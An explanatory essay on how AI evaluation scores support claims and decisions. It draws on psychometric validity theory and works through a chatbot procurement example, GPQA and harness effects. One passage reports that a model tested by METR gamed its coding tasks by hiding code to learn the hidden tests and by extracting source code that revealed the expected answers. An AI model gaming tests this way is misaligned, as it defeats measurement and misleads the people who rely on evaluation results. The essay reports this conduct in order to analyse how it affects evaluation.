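# How evaluation results support claims and decisions about AI systems

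## Who produces evaluations, who relies on them, and what validity means

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system together with an interpretation of the result. Developers evaluate their own models, research institutes and government bodies evaluate models built by others, and the scores appear in product announcements, safety reports and sales documents. The people who act on a score, such as buyers, regulators and committees that decide on releases, are usually not the people who produced it. Psychologists and educators have argued for roughly a century about whether a score on a school exam, aptitude test or personality questionnaire justifies a given action. They call this the question of validity.

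Suppose a public agency that pays housing benefit wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions, and one vendor's bid describes its product as "94% accurate". The vendor got this figure by writing 500 questions about housing benefit, putting them to the chatbot and having a grader mark the replies, of which 470 passed. The agency has the figure and must decide whether to make the chatbot available to the public.

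AI researchers often use "evaluation" for all of the different steps between the 470 marks and the agency's signature. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a systematic review of 52 studies on recommended practice, reports that the word's meaning ranges from a narrow protocol for measuring performance to an assessment of systemic risk, and that each study's advice depends heavily on which meaning it uses. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines its terms more strictly. Measurement means assigning a value to a property of a system, such as 470 of 500 replies correct. Evaluation means interpreting one or more measurements in context to learn something about the system, such as taking the 470 as a sign that the chatbot handles housing benefit questions well. A claim is what someone asserts about the system, in this case "94% accurate", which doesn't mention the 500 questions.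 The paper counts decisions as a kind of claim, but the two are worth separating in the tender because the vendor makes the claim and the agency makes the decision.

The vendor is the evaluation producer, the party that builds or runs an evaluation and reports its result. The agency is the evaluation user, the party that relies on the reported result. The vendor wanted to know how many of its 500 questions the current version gets right, probably to see whether last month's changes helped. The agency wants to know how often a tenant who types in a question at night will get an answer that costs her money, and whether she would have done better on the phone. The vendor can answer its own question honestly without answering the agency's.

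*Understanding validity and fairness issues in high stakes*, a policy brief about standardized tests from Teachers College, Columbia University, distinguishes those who make a test, those who take it, and those who use the results to make decisions. In the tender, the first two are nearly the same, because the vendor wrote the questions and built the chatbot that answers them. The vendor also wants the contract, so it has a stake in the results.

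### Criteria, constructs and five forms of validity

How a claim can be checked depends largely on whether it is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the 2,000 questions in the agency's correspondence archive. Anyone with the archive and a marking guide can check whether the chatbot reaches 90% on those questions. A construct is an abstract property, such as "understanding of the benefit rules" or "trustworthiness", that people can measure only through indicators. Marked replies are indicators of understanding, and they may be good or bad ones.

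"94% accurate" is an incomplete claim about a criterion, because the tender does not specify what the chatbot is accurate at. A busy official will read it as either a different criterion (accurate on our citizens' questions) or a construct (reliable), neither of which the vendor measured.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a result. Salaudeen and colleagues consider five forms most relevant to current AI evaluation.

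| Form | The question | The question in the tender |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover the relevant cases and leave out irrelevant ones? | Do the 500 questions include appeals, overpayments and shared tenancies, or mostly office hours? |
| Criterion validity | Does the result predict, or agree with, an outcome or standard measured separately? | Do chatbots with higher scores on this test also make fewer mistakes when benefit officers check live conversations? |
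| Construct validity | Does the result reflect the abstract property that people take it to measure? | Does 94% reflect a grasp of the rules, or close familiarity with the wording of the agency's website? |
| External validity | Does the result hold in settings other than the one tested? | Does accuracy stay near 94% when the questions arrive misspelt and half finished, from a phone? |
| Consequential validity | Does interpreting and using the result have the intended effects? | If the agency buys on the strength of the 94% and cuts its phone line, do some tenants end up with no help at all? |

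Two of the five kinds of validity have subdivisions. Criterion validity is predictive when the outcome comes later (complaints over the next year) and concurrent when the comparison happens at the same time (an officer answers the same questions that day). For construct validity, researchers check whether the parts of a test relate to each other as the theory of the construct implies, whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and whether scores are unrelated to things that shouldn't matter. For example, the vendor's scores should not rise and fall with the length of the replies. Theorists dispute whether these are separate kinds of validity or facets of one, and whether consequences belong on the list, but an agency can ask a vendor about all five without settling that dispute.

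### From valid tests to valid inferences

In the first half of the twentieth century, testers commonly defined validity as the correlation between a test score and an outside criterion. An aptitude test, for example, was valid if it predicted job performance. This definition works as long as there is a trustworthy criterion, but there is none for a test of anxiety or hostility. An American Psychological Association committee that met from 1950 to 1954 therefore added construct validity as a new category alongside predictive, concurrent and content validity.

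In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), committee members Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that coefficient and a description of the experiment and its sample are enough. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because the same correlation could also mean that X measures academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale would help, and so would negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims. The second claim needs far more support than the first, even though the test and the coefficient are the same. Cronbach and Meehl therefore write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and most later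 theory starts from that sentence.

Cronbach and Meehl also considered the person who relies on a test, whom they call its consumer. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that tie it to other constructs and to observable things (a nomological network), and two people can attach different networks to the same word. If A takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and B includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades B that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade A that it does not. A consumer who rejects the test author's theory cannot accept the author's validation and has to validate the test again. The word "accurate" can cause the same problem. The vendor may count a reply as accurate when it agrees with the agency's website, while the agency cares whether the reply is right for this tenant, who has two jobs and a lodger.

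Their advice on reporting would have improved the tender. A test's author should state the proposed interpretation, how well they think the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind it. Until such evidence is available, a consumer isn't justified in basing a final decision on the test, and can at most use it for suggestions to confirm by other means. "94% accurate" only vaguely indicates an interpretation, and it leaves out both the supporting evidence and the author's judgment of how strong that evidence is.

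In 1989 Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, extended the definition of validity to include the actions people take on the basis of test scores. He restated the definition in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* in 1995, describing validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. Messick treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, which depends on the questions, who responded and the setting. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that including actions combines two incompatible concerns.

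Messick names two ways a score can misrepresent what a test is meant to measure, and both apply to the chatbot. First, the test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, as the vendor's would if it had no questions about appeals. Second, something irrelevant to the construct can affect the scores. Irrelevant difficulty lowers them, as when a strict grader fails correct replies because their phrasing differs from the reference answer. Irrelevant easiness raises them. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well, and a chatbot would have the same advantage if its training data included the vendor's questions. Both effects can occur in one test, so strict grading could lower a score of 94% while familiar questions raise it.

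### What producers and users owe each other

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the testing profession's rulebook, *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014). They treat the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake, because each interpretation of test scores for each use needs its own support. For instance, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not justify a school in using it to judge teachers.

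The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* make validation a joint responsibility of test developers and users. The developer should state how users should interpret the scores and for what purpose, which population and construct the test covers, and what evidence supports that interpretation. If nobody has examined a likely interpretation, the developer should warn users against it. The developer should also describe the conditions of data collection in enough detail for users to judge whether the findings apply to their own setting. Users are ultimately responsible for evaluating this information in the setting where they will use the test. A user who wants to interpret the scores in a new way has to justify that interpretation and, if necessary, gather new evidence.

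One of their examples shows how responsibility is divided between a test's developer and its user. A school district screens children with a kindergarten readiness test and turns away those with low scores. If higher scores predict better performance on kindergarten tasks, the scores are a sound measure of readiness and the developer has done its part. The district is still responsible for checking its screening policy, which would do harm even with an accurate test if the low-scoring children would gain the most from a year in kindergarten.

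Under the same division of responsibility, the vendor is responsible for the claim that the chatbot scores 94% on a specified type of question, marked under a specified scheme. The agency is responsible for deciding that this is good enough for its tenants. If the vendor also promises fewer complaints or shorter queues in its tender, it must show why those results should be expected.

The three bodies wrote these rules for tests that people take, and nothing in them binds an AI vendor. Even for human tests, NCME's page on the 2014 edition, *Testing Standards*, lists among the new technology issues a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them, as in automated essay scoring. An agency that asks a chatbot vendor for its questions and grading instructions can expect the vendor to object that they are proprietary. According to *Actual Interpretations and Use of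 Scores as Aspects of Validity*, discussion of validity has also centred on the interpretations and uses that developers intend, rather than on how users actually interpret and use scores.

### The four inferences behind a 94%

A demand for "evidence for each interpretation" doesn't specify where to begin. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, had argued since 1992 for starting with a written argument. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) sets out his full approach, which is to write down every inference that leads from the test responses to the interpretation and use, with the assumptions behind each, then judge whether the whole is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. This written chain of inferences can be called a "validity argument". Kane describes four kinds of inference, and the agency needs all four.

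Scoring turns the chatbot's 500 replies into the figure of 470 correct. That figure depends on the marking rule being right and on the grader applying it properly. Both are hard to ensure when a reply runs to three paragraphs and gets the entitlement right but the deadline wrong. The grader may also be another language model, with reliability problems of its own. Even a modest grading fault can change the result considerably. If the grader passed every correct reply but also half of the wrong ones, 30 of the 470 passes would be mistakes. The chatbot would then have answered 440 questions correctly, for an accuracy on the test of 88% rather than 94%.

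Generalization is the step from these 500 questions to all the questions the vendor could equally well have asked. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam board group Cambridge Assessment, uses Kane's term for this larger set, the universe of generalisation, meaning the range of tasks the assessment might reasonably have included. The assumption is that the 500 are a fair and large enough sample of it. If the vendor drew them at random, the standard error is the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 / 500, or about 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 92% to 96%. With 100 questions, it would run from about 89% to 99%. If the vendor instead wrote 50 questions and rephrased each ten times, the 500 provide much less information than the formula implies.

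The next step, extrapolation, is the first to involve the agency's tenants. It goes from performance on test-like questions to performance on the questions tenants will actually send, and it assumes that both require the same abilities and that nothing in live use interferes. Suppose 70% of real questions resemble the vendor's and the chatbot gets 94% of those right, while the remaining 30% depend on the details of a person's own case and it gets 60% of those right. Overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 60, or about 84%. A test with 5,000 questions of the vendor's kind could reduce the margin of error to about 0.7 points, but the estimate would still be about ten points too high for the agency's purpose. The agency would learn more by having officers check a few hundred conversations from a pilot.

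The last inference uses a decision rule, such as "buy if accuracy exceeds 90%", to get from expected performance to an action. It rests on the assumption that following the rule turns out better than the alternatives, given the harm mistakes cause. At 84% accuracy and 10,000 questions a month, the chatbot gives 1,600 wrong answers. The agency may reasonably accept these if most concern office hours, but probably should not if they concern the deadline for an appeal. The decision also depends on what the chatbot is compared with, since a phone line whose staff are right 95% of the time but reach only half of the callers could serve tenants worse. As with the kindergarten test, accuracy alone cannot settle the decision, and two agencies could agree that the chatbot is 84% accurate and rightly decide differently.

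Support for one inference does not make up for a gap in another, a point AERA, APA and NCME stress about the propositions behind any use of a test. The vendor and the agency also hold different parts of the evidence. Only the vendor has the questions, the replies and the grader's instructions, so the agency cannot check scoring or generalization unless the vendor shares them. The agency has the records of what tenants ask and knows how a wrong answer harms them. A vendor without either cannot support the other two inferences, however careful its test.

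## Matching the evidence to the kind of claim

The support that the vendor's 94% needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Salaudeen and colleagues turn this into a procedure in *Measurement to Meaning*. In their main example, an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for secondary-school pupils. One person concludes that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. Both rely on the same evidence, but the second conclusion also covers common sense, adaptability and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), and an Olympiad score reveals little about those.

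Salaudeen and colleagues consider the linear algebra claim reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That reason is weaker than they suggest, since pupils can solve the competition's problems with school mathematics. A language model that does well on them was probably also trained on linear algebra textbooks, but then that training supports the claim and the Olympiad score adds little. Someone who cares about linear algebra should test the system on linear algebra questions, and the procedure often leads to advice like this.

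### Three questions about a claim

The evaluation user first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's questions, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The user then checks whether the test measured that same criterion or construct. If it measured something else, the user works out whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. The answers determine which of the five forms of validity need the most evidence. Content and external validity always need checking, because any claim worth making extends to questions the system has not yet been asked.

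The simplest case is a claim about the criterion that the test measured, such as "this system solves Olympiad problems accurately". Criterion and construct validity hold trivially because the claim involves no other outcome and no abstract property. The user still has to check that the test covers all the subject areas in the competition and that accuracy holds on new problems and in other formats. Most traditional AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are used for claims of this kind.

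When the claim instead concerns a different criterion, as when someone infers textbook accuracy from Olympiad accuracy, criterion validity matters most. The user needs evidence that Olympiad scores predict textbook scores, which they can get by running a number of systems on both tests. Salaudeen and colleagues list restricted range among the risks, and it is a serious one for buyers. Suppose the two scores correlate 0.8 across every model on the market, but a buyer considers only the leading models, whose Olympiad scores have a standard deviation a quarter as large. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation among those models is 0.8 × 0.25 / √(1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.0625), or about 0.32. The Olympiad test would then help the buyer rule out weak models but be of little help in choosing among the leading ones.

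When there is no data on the outcome and no accepted standard for comparison, the inference has to pass through a construct. For example, one might infer from a system's success on Olympiad problems that it is good at mathematical reasoning, and therefore that it will solve textbook questions. Each step needs its own evidence, and even two well-supported steps can support the conclusion only weakly. Olympiad accuracy might correlate 0.7 with mathematical reasoning, which might in turn correlate 0.7 with textbook accuracy. If reasoning is all that links the two scores, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If other things also affect them, the correlation could be anywhere from about zero to one (0.49 ± 0.51, where 0.51 is 1 − 0.7²).

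Construct validity is essential when a claim is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. Scores meant to measure mathematical reasoning should agree with expert assessments of it and should not track verbal fluency or memorization. Independence from unrelated abilities (discriminant validity) is hard to show for AI models because newer and larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so scores on nearly any two tests correlate.

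These questions suggest that the housing agency should next run the chatbot on a random sample from its correspondence archive. That would measure something very close to what the agency cares about, so it would need much less argument to support its claim. The questions do not settle consequential validity, which depends on what people do once they believe the claim.

### Three claims from 448 science questions

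The most detailed application of the procedure concerns GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. An early system based on GPT-4 scored 39%.

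Developers have since reported much higher scores and drawn broader conclusions from them. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel, a co-author of the framework, says that Anthropic presented a GPQA score of 87% as its figure for "graduate level reasoning" when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. She adds that GPQA's makers built it for a different purpose, to study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do.

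Salaudeen and colleagues rate three claims that someone might base on GPQA accuracy. A rating of "reasonable" means the evidence addresses the obvious risks to validity.

| Claim | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable (not needed for this claim) | Reasonable | Caution |
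| AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialized scientific domains | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| AI systems have general reasoning abilities | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Caution |

The multiple-choice claim rates well because experts wrote the questions and the gap between expert and non-expert scores suggests the questions require specialized knowledge. It gets one "caution" because readers may mistake a high score for real expertise in the three sciences.

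The claim about specialized domains leaves out the words "multiple-choice" and the names of the three subjects, and these omissions alone lower every rating to "caution". GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering. Its multiple-choice format may reward recognizing an answer over working one out, and its makers did not compare GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams.

The evidence that GPQA measures general reasoning is insufficient on three counts: it doesn't separate reasoning from recall, nobody had compared it with established reasoning tests such as the logic sections of law school admission tests, and it covers only science. Content validity is rated "caution" instead because the questions require some reasoning beyond recall.

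Salaudeen and colleagues call these ratings subjective, and for brevity they considered only the evidence in GPQA's own paper. Some of the ratings are generous. They judge external validity reasonable for the multiple-choice claim because the format resembles academic exams, but they also state that generalization is unverified, since nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the policy brief drawn from the paper, is meant to keep readers from believing more than the evidence supports. But it omits that reservation and states that GPQA ensures external validity "by demonstrating generalization to other external graduate-level assessments". An official who read only the brief would believe something stronger than the paper supports.

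The procedure's opening question also poses a problem. In the paper, the object of the claim about specialized domains is "domain-specific scientific competency", which sounds like a construct, but the next line gives accuracy on such questions as the criterion. Either way, the claim needs results on questions from other sciences, but if its object is a construct, it also needs an account of what scientific competence consists of. Salaudeen and colleagues partly resolve this by noting that strong enough criterion evidence may make construct validity trivial.

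ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and another of the paper's case studies, has evidence of that kind. Studies have found that models that classify ImageNet photographs well also tend to do well on other image collections, and that pretraining on ImageNet helps models learn new visual tasks. These findings support the claim that ImageNet accuracy predicts success on related image tasks. They offer much less support for the claim that it shows "visual understanding", because classifying photographs does not test spatial reasoning or grasp of context.

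The brief, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published for policymakers, reduces the framework to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. For example, high scores on standardized maths tests might support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but high Olympiad scores are weak evidence that it is intelligent. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act already uses benchmark performance in classifying models by risk. They recommend that governments require developers to state, before deploying a system in critical areas such as healthcare, which capability claims their evaluations are designed to support and why the evidence is valid. This would rightly make the evaluation producer responsible for stating the claim. But the recommendation is incomplete because it doesn't assign anyone to check the developer's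 reasons, and a developer can write a plausible justification for a weak test.

### Nomological networks

A claim about reasoning would be easier to judge if there were a written account of what else should be true of a system that reasons. Cronbach and Meehl proposed nomological networks to provide this kind of account. *Measurement to Meaning* includes one for human intelligence based on the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests. It connects general intelligence to narrower abilities such as working memory, and connects those abilities to tasks such as repeating a string of digits. If scores on a new test of working memory were unrelated to how many digits people can repeat, psychologists would suspect the test or revise the network.

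AI researchers have no explicit network of this kind, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a missing piece. They also warn that the human breakdown of intelligence does not necessarily apply to machines. One reason is that models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, were sensitive to the order of the answer options. An examiner can usually assume that a person who knows an answer will pick it wherever it appears, but evaluators have to check whether this is true of a model.

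Without a network, rival explanations of the same score are hard to rule out. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes this point using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that the same observations always fit several incompatible generalizations. A high score on a legal benchmark could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. These explanations fit the score equally well but predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current law. Adding more questions of the same type to the benchmark may not distinguish them.

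Even a simple account of "mathematical reasoning" would include predictions that could prove false. A model's accuracy should stay about the same when the numbers in a problem change. It should be no higher on problems with published solutions than on equally hard new ones. Models with higher accuracy should also be better at finding mistakes in proofs they didn't write. A system that solved Olympiad problems but failed these checks would look more like one that remembers solutions. The term "graduate-level reasoning" means little more than a score on GPQA until researchers commit to similar predictions about it.

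Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have historically found nomological networks hard to put into practice. Psychologists have had the same trouble, despite working on it since 1955. Completing a network before accepting any claim about a model's abilities would take a long time, so there is a good case for limiting claims to criteria wherever the decision allows.

### Disputes over what validity is

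Messick held that construct validity covers content, predictions and consequences, because all of them bear on what a score means. On this view, no claim can do without construct validity. Lissitz and Samuelsen objected in 2007 that this obscures the differences between uses of tests and the evidence each use requires. They prefer to judge a test by its purpose, which may be to guide a decision, support a theory or bring about some effect. Salaudeen and colleagues agree with them. If Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts linear algebra accuracy, a buyer can use it for that purpose while researchers still disagree about what mathematical reasoning is.

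A defender of Messick can reply that a prediction nobody understands may stop working without warning. Suppose developers start training their models heavily on Olympiad problems. Olympiad scores rise but linear algebra scores don't, and the old correlation misleads buyers until somebody repeats the study. Anyone who knew why the two scores were correlated could have predicted this. Lissitz and Samuelsen's approach still seems more practical for buyers, as long as they note which models the evidence came from and look for new evidence when the models change.

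The dispute matters less in practice than in theory. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies Messick's unified theory to metrics for scoring machine-written text. It relies on concurrent validity where a validated reference criterion is available and on construct validity where there is none. Salaudeen and colleagues reach a similar division from the opposite side of the dispute.

Borsboom and colleagues rejected the shared premise in 2004. They hold that validity belongs to the test itself, and that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. They treat whether anyone should use the test as a separate question. If a model's GPQA score rises because its developer trained it on leaked questions, better reasoning did not cause the rise. On this view, GPQA is to that extent failing to measure reasoning, however people use the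 result.

Salaudeen and colleagues find this position theoretically clean but reject it because it leaves out how people use test results to make decisions. That is a reason to ask further questions about use, but Borsboom could agree to ask them without calling them questions about validity. His causal condition is valuable to evaluation users because it requires more than a correlation. His condition that the attribute exists is harder to apply. Nobody has shown that AI models have a single property that could be called "graduate-level reasoning", so it is unclear how anyone could establish that GPQA is valid in Borsboom's sense.

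AI researchers appear to start measuring before they have decided what to measure, according to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They distinguish four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments, and the measurements of individual instances. For stereotyping, the background concept is everything people might mean by the word, and the systematized concept is an explicit definition. The instrument might be a set of instructions for annotators on how to label a system's outputs, and the measurements are the labels they assign. Wallach and colleagues observe that researchers appear to skip the systematized concept and go straight to the instrument. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* reports that about half the papers in a review of benchmarks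 did not clearly define what they intended to measure.

The four levels come from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (2024) uses them to locate validity problems, which it describes as slippage between levels. For example, annotators' instructions may miss part of what the definition covers, which nobody can check without a written definition.

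Salaudeen and colleagues accept the need for definitions but want more, since a definition of one concept doesn't state how it relates to others. Wallach and colleagues start from a concept and work towards a test, but Salaudeen and colleagues also allow starting from an existing score and working out which claims it can support. The two groups share an aim, since *Position* (2025), a later version of Wallach's paper, describes evaluation itself as making and justifying claims about a system. An evaluation producer designing a new test should follow Wallach. The housing agency already has a score and a deadline, so it has little choice but to work backwards. Working backwards is risky because anyone who picks the claim after seeing the scores can find one that fits. The claim therefore needs a fresh test before anybody relies on it.

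According to Reynolds, Freiesleben argued in 2026 that an inferential account of validity cannot explain what a term like "reasoning" means, and that researchers should instead embed capability benchmarks in nomological networks. Someone could list every inference and assumption linking a GPQA score to "reasoning" without explaining what the word means.

Reynolds replies that his use of validity arguments never attributes reasoning to a system. A law firm can study whether benchmark results predict the quality of its memos without taking a view on whether the model reasons. He adds that even a well-supported claim about a model's reasoning would not show that the ability survives when a developer builds the model into a document search product, or that lawyers catch the product's errors. This is a good answer for users who need a criterion, but it doesn't help with claims about constructs,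 for which Salaudeen and colleagues also require a network. Their procedure can therefore show that a developer lacks the evidence for "graduate-level reasoning", but not yet how to complete that evidence.

### When a narrower claim is enough

The central idea of Salaudeen and colleagues' framework is that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim. They think critics of AI evaluation are too quick to discard a measurement when it fails to capture the intended concept. For example, a model's score on Olympiad problems can establish its accuracy on those problems even if it doesn't show that the model can reason. This matters to people who use evaluations because nobody can build a separate test for every claim, and the score they have may be the only one they will get.

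Whether narrowing a claim can make up for a flawed test depends on the flaw. Gaps in coverage are easy to handle, because the user can leave the missing topics out of the claim. Modest errors in the answer key are manageable too. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so that a model that knew everything would score about 95%. The benchmark would still show that a model scoring 87% is much better than one scoring 39%. It would be poor evidence for ranking two models at 93% and 95%, so a careful user would not claim that either is better.

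Other faults weaken the narrow claim as much as the broad one. If a model trained on the benchmark's questions and answers, its score may show only that it can reproduce them. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that GPQA's difficulty for non-experts with web access may not be enough to rule this out. They list the problem under the claim about general reasoning, but it also affects the multiple-choice claim, which is about questions the model hasn't seen too. Marking errors also undermine both claims.

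A narrow claim can also be well supported and still be of little use to its reader. In her talk, Reuel imagines one user who looks at the GPQA score and wonders whether Claude can write a research paper, and another who wants help with high-school homework. GPQA best supports a claim about answering graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, which is not what either user needs. The student can probably rely on the model for answers to physics homework, since school physics is easier, but the score is no evidence that the model explains those answers well. The researcher learns almost nothing from the score about whether the model can design a study or judge what is worth publishing. Narrowing the claim keeps its producer from overstating the result, but both users still have to infer whether the model can do what they need.

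Combining several narrow claims does not always support a broader one. Even if two inferences are each well supported, making one after the other may not be. Reynolds writes this as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are inferences, "Warr" means that an inference has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making C₁ and then C₂. For example, a benchmark may support conclusions about how a base model answers further questions of the same type, and a law firm's trial may support conclusions about memos that a search tool drafts and lawyers then review. Both sets of conclusions can be sound, but the benchmark result is not a premise of the firm's conclusion, because it concerns a different system doing different work. If the trial is good enough, the firm doesn't need the benchmark for this purpose.

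Reynolds describes vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) based on how they had built them. Magesh and colleagues (2025) then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The design may have justified expecting fewer errors, but the vendors claimed there were none.

The housing agency can use the 94% in a similarly limited way. The score is a fair reason to shortlist the chatbot if the vendor shows its questions and marking scheme. If two rivals report 92% and 95% on their own tests, the agency shouldn't rank the three on those figures, because each vendor measured something different. It could instead ask all three chatbots the same few hundred questions from its archive and compare the results.

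## From a score to a statement about performance or capability

Suppose the housing agency puts the same 300 questions from its archive to three chatbots and has to mark the 900 replies. Benefit officers could do it in a few days, but most evaluation producers leave the marking to software. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, in which a program compares each reply with a stored answer, for at least some of the scoring. Another language model judged the replies in 17.1%, and people rated them in 13.0%.

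Exact matching fails when a correct answer is in the wrong form, or when no reply that follows the instructions could match the stored answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the second problem in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 puzzles asked for a two-step route such as "west north", so a model that followed the instructions got these wrong. Of the 53 models in the study, 47 scored zero on all 52 puzzles, and each lost 5.2 points because of this fault in the test.

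A judge model can accept a correct answer in any wording, but it also makes mistakes. If a chatbot is correct a fraction *a* of the time, and the judge passes a fraction *s* of correct replies and *f* of wrong ones, the reported score is a·s + (1 − a)·f. If a judge passes 95% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones, a chatbot that is correct 90% of the time scores 87.5%, and one that is correct 60% of the time scores 65%. The better chatbot still scores higher, but the gap between them is 22.5 points instead of 30.

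The chatbots' ranking can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose chatbot A is right 80% of the time and B 76%, but B writes more fluently, and the judge passes half of B's wrong replies but only 20% of A's. A then scores 80% and B about 84%, so the agency would buy the worse product. To catch this, officers would have to mark a random sample of each chatbot's replies by hand and compare their marks with the judge's. A hundred replies from a chatbot that is usually right contain few wrong ones, so the estimate of *f* will be rough.

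Bean and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own work, which used GPT-4o mini to screen 2,189 articles for relevance. They compared the model's choices with human labels on 50 of the articles. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed articles and wrongly included ones, was 84%. People reviewed all the articles it kept but none of the relevant ones it rejected.

Desai and colleagues tried a different check, rescoring four benchmarks with a second judge model, and none of their main findings changed. This is reassuring about patterns across many models, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so a second judge doesn't replace marking by hand.

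### One model, several scores

Even when marking is accurate, the evaluation producer still has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, had trouble deciding this when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half of the time.

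GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to learn the contents of the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

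| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

A company that wants to hand programming work to a model should count cheating as failure, because code that passes the tests without doing the task is no use to it. But 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the cheating attempts as successes has the opposite problem, because it credits the model with programming it didn't do.

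Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated resemble the others. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure is specific to one set of instructions.

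METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon.

A score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, software and limits that surround a model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores for that model of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning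 between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

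ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things, and it now publishes both results. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a firm gets by building on OpenAI's service with those features switched on. Identical conditions may still favor some models, because a model that normally relies on its stored reasoning loses more when the harness removes that reasoning.

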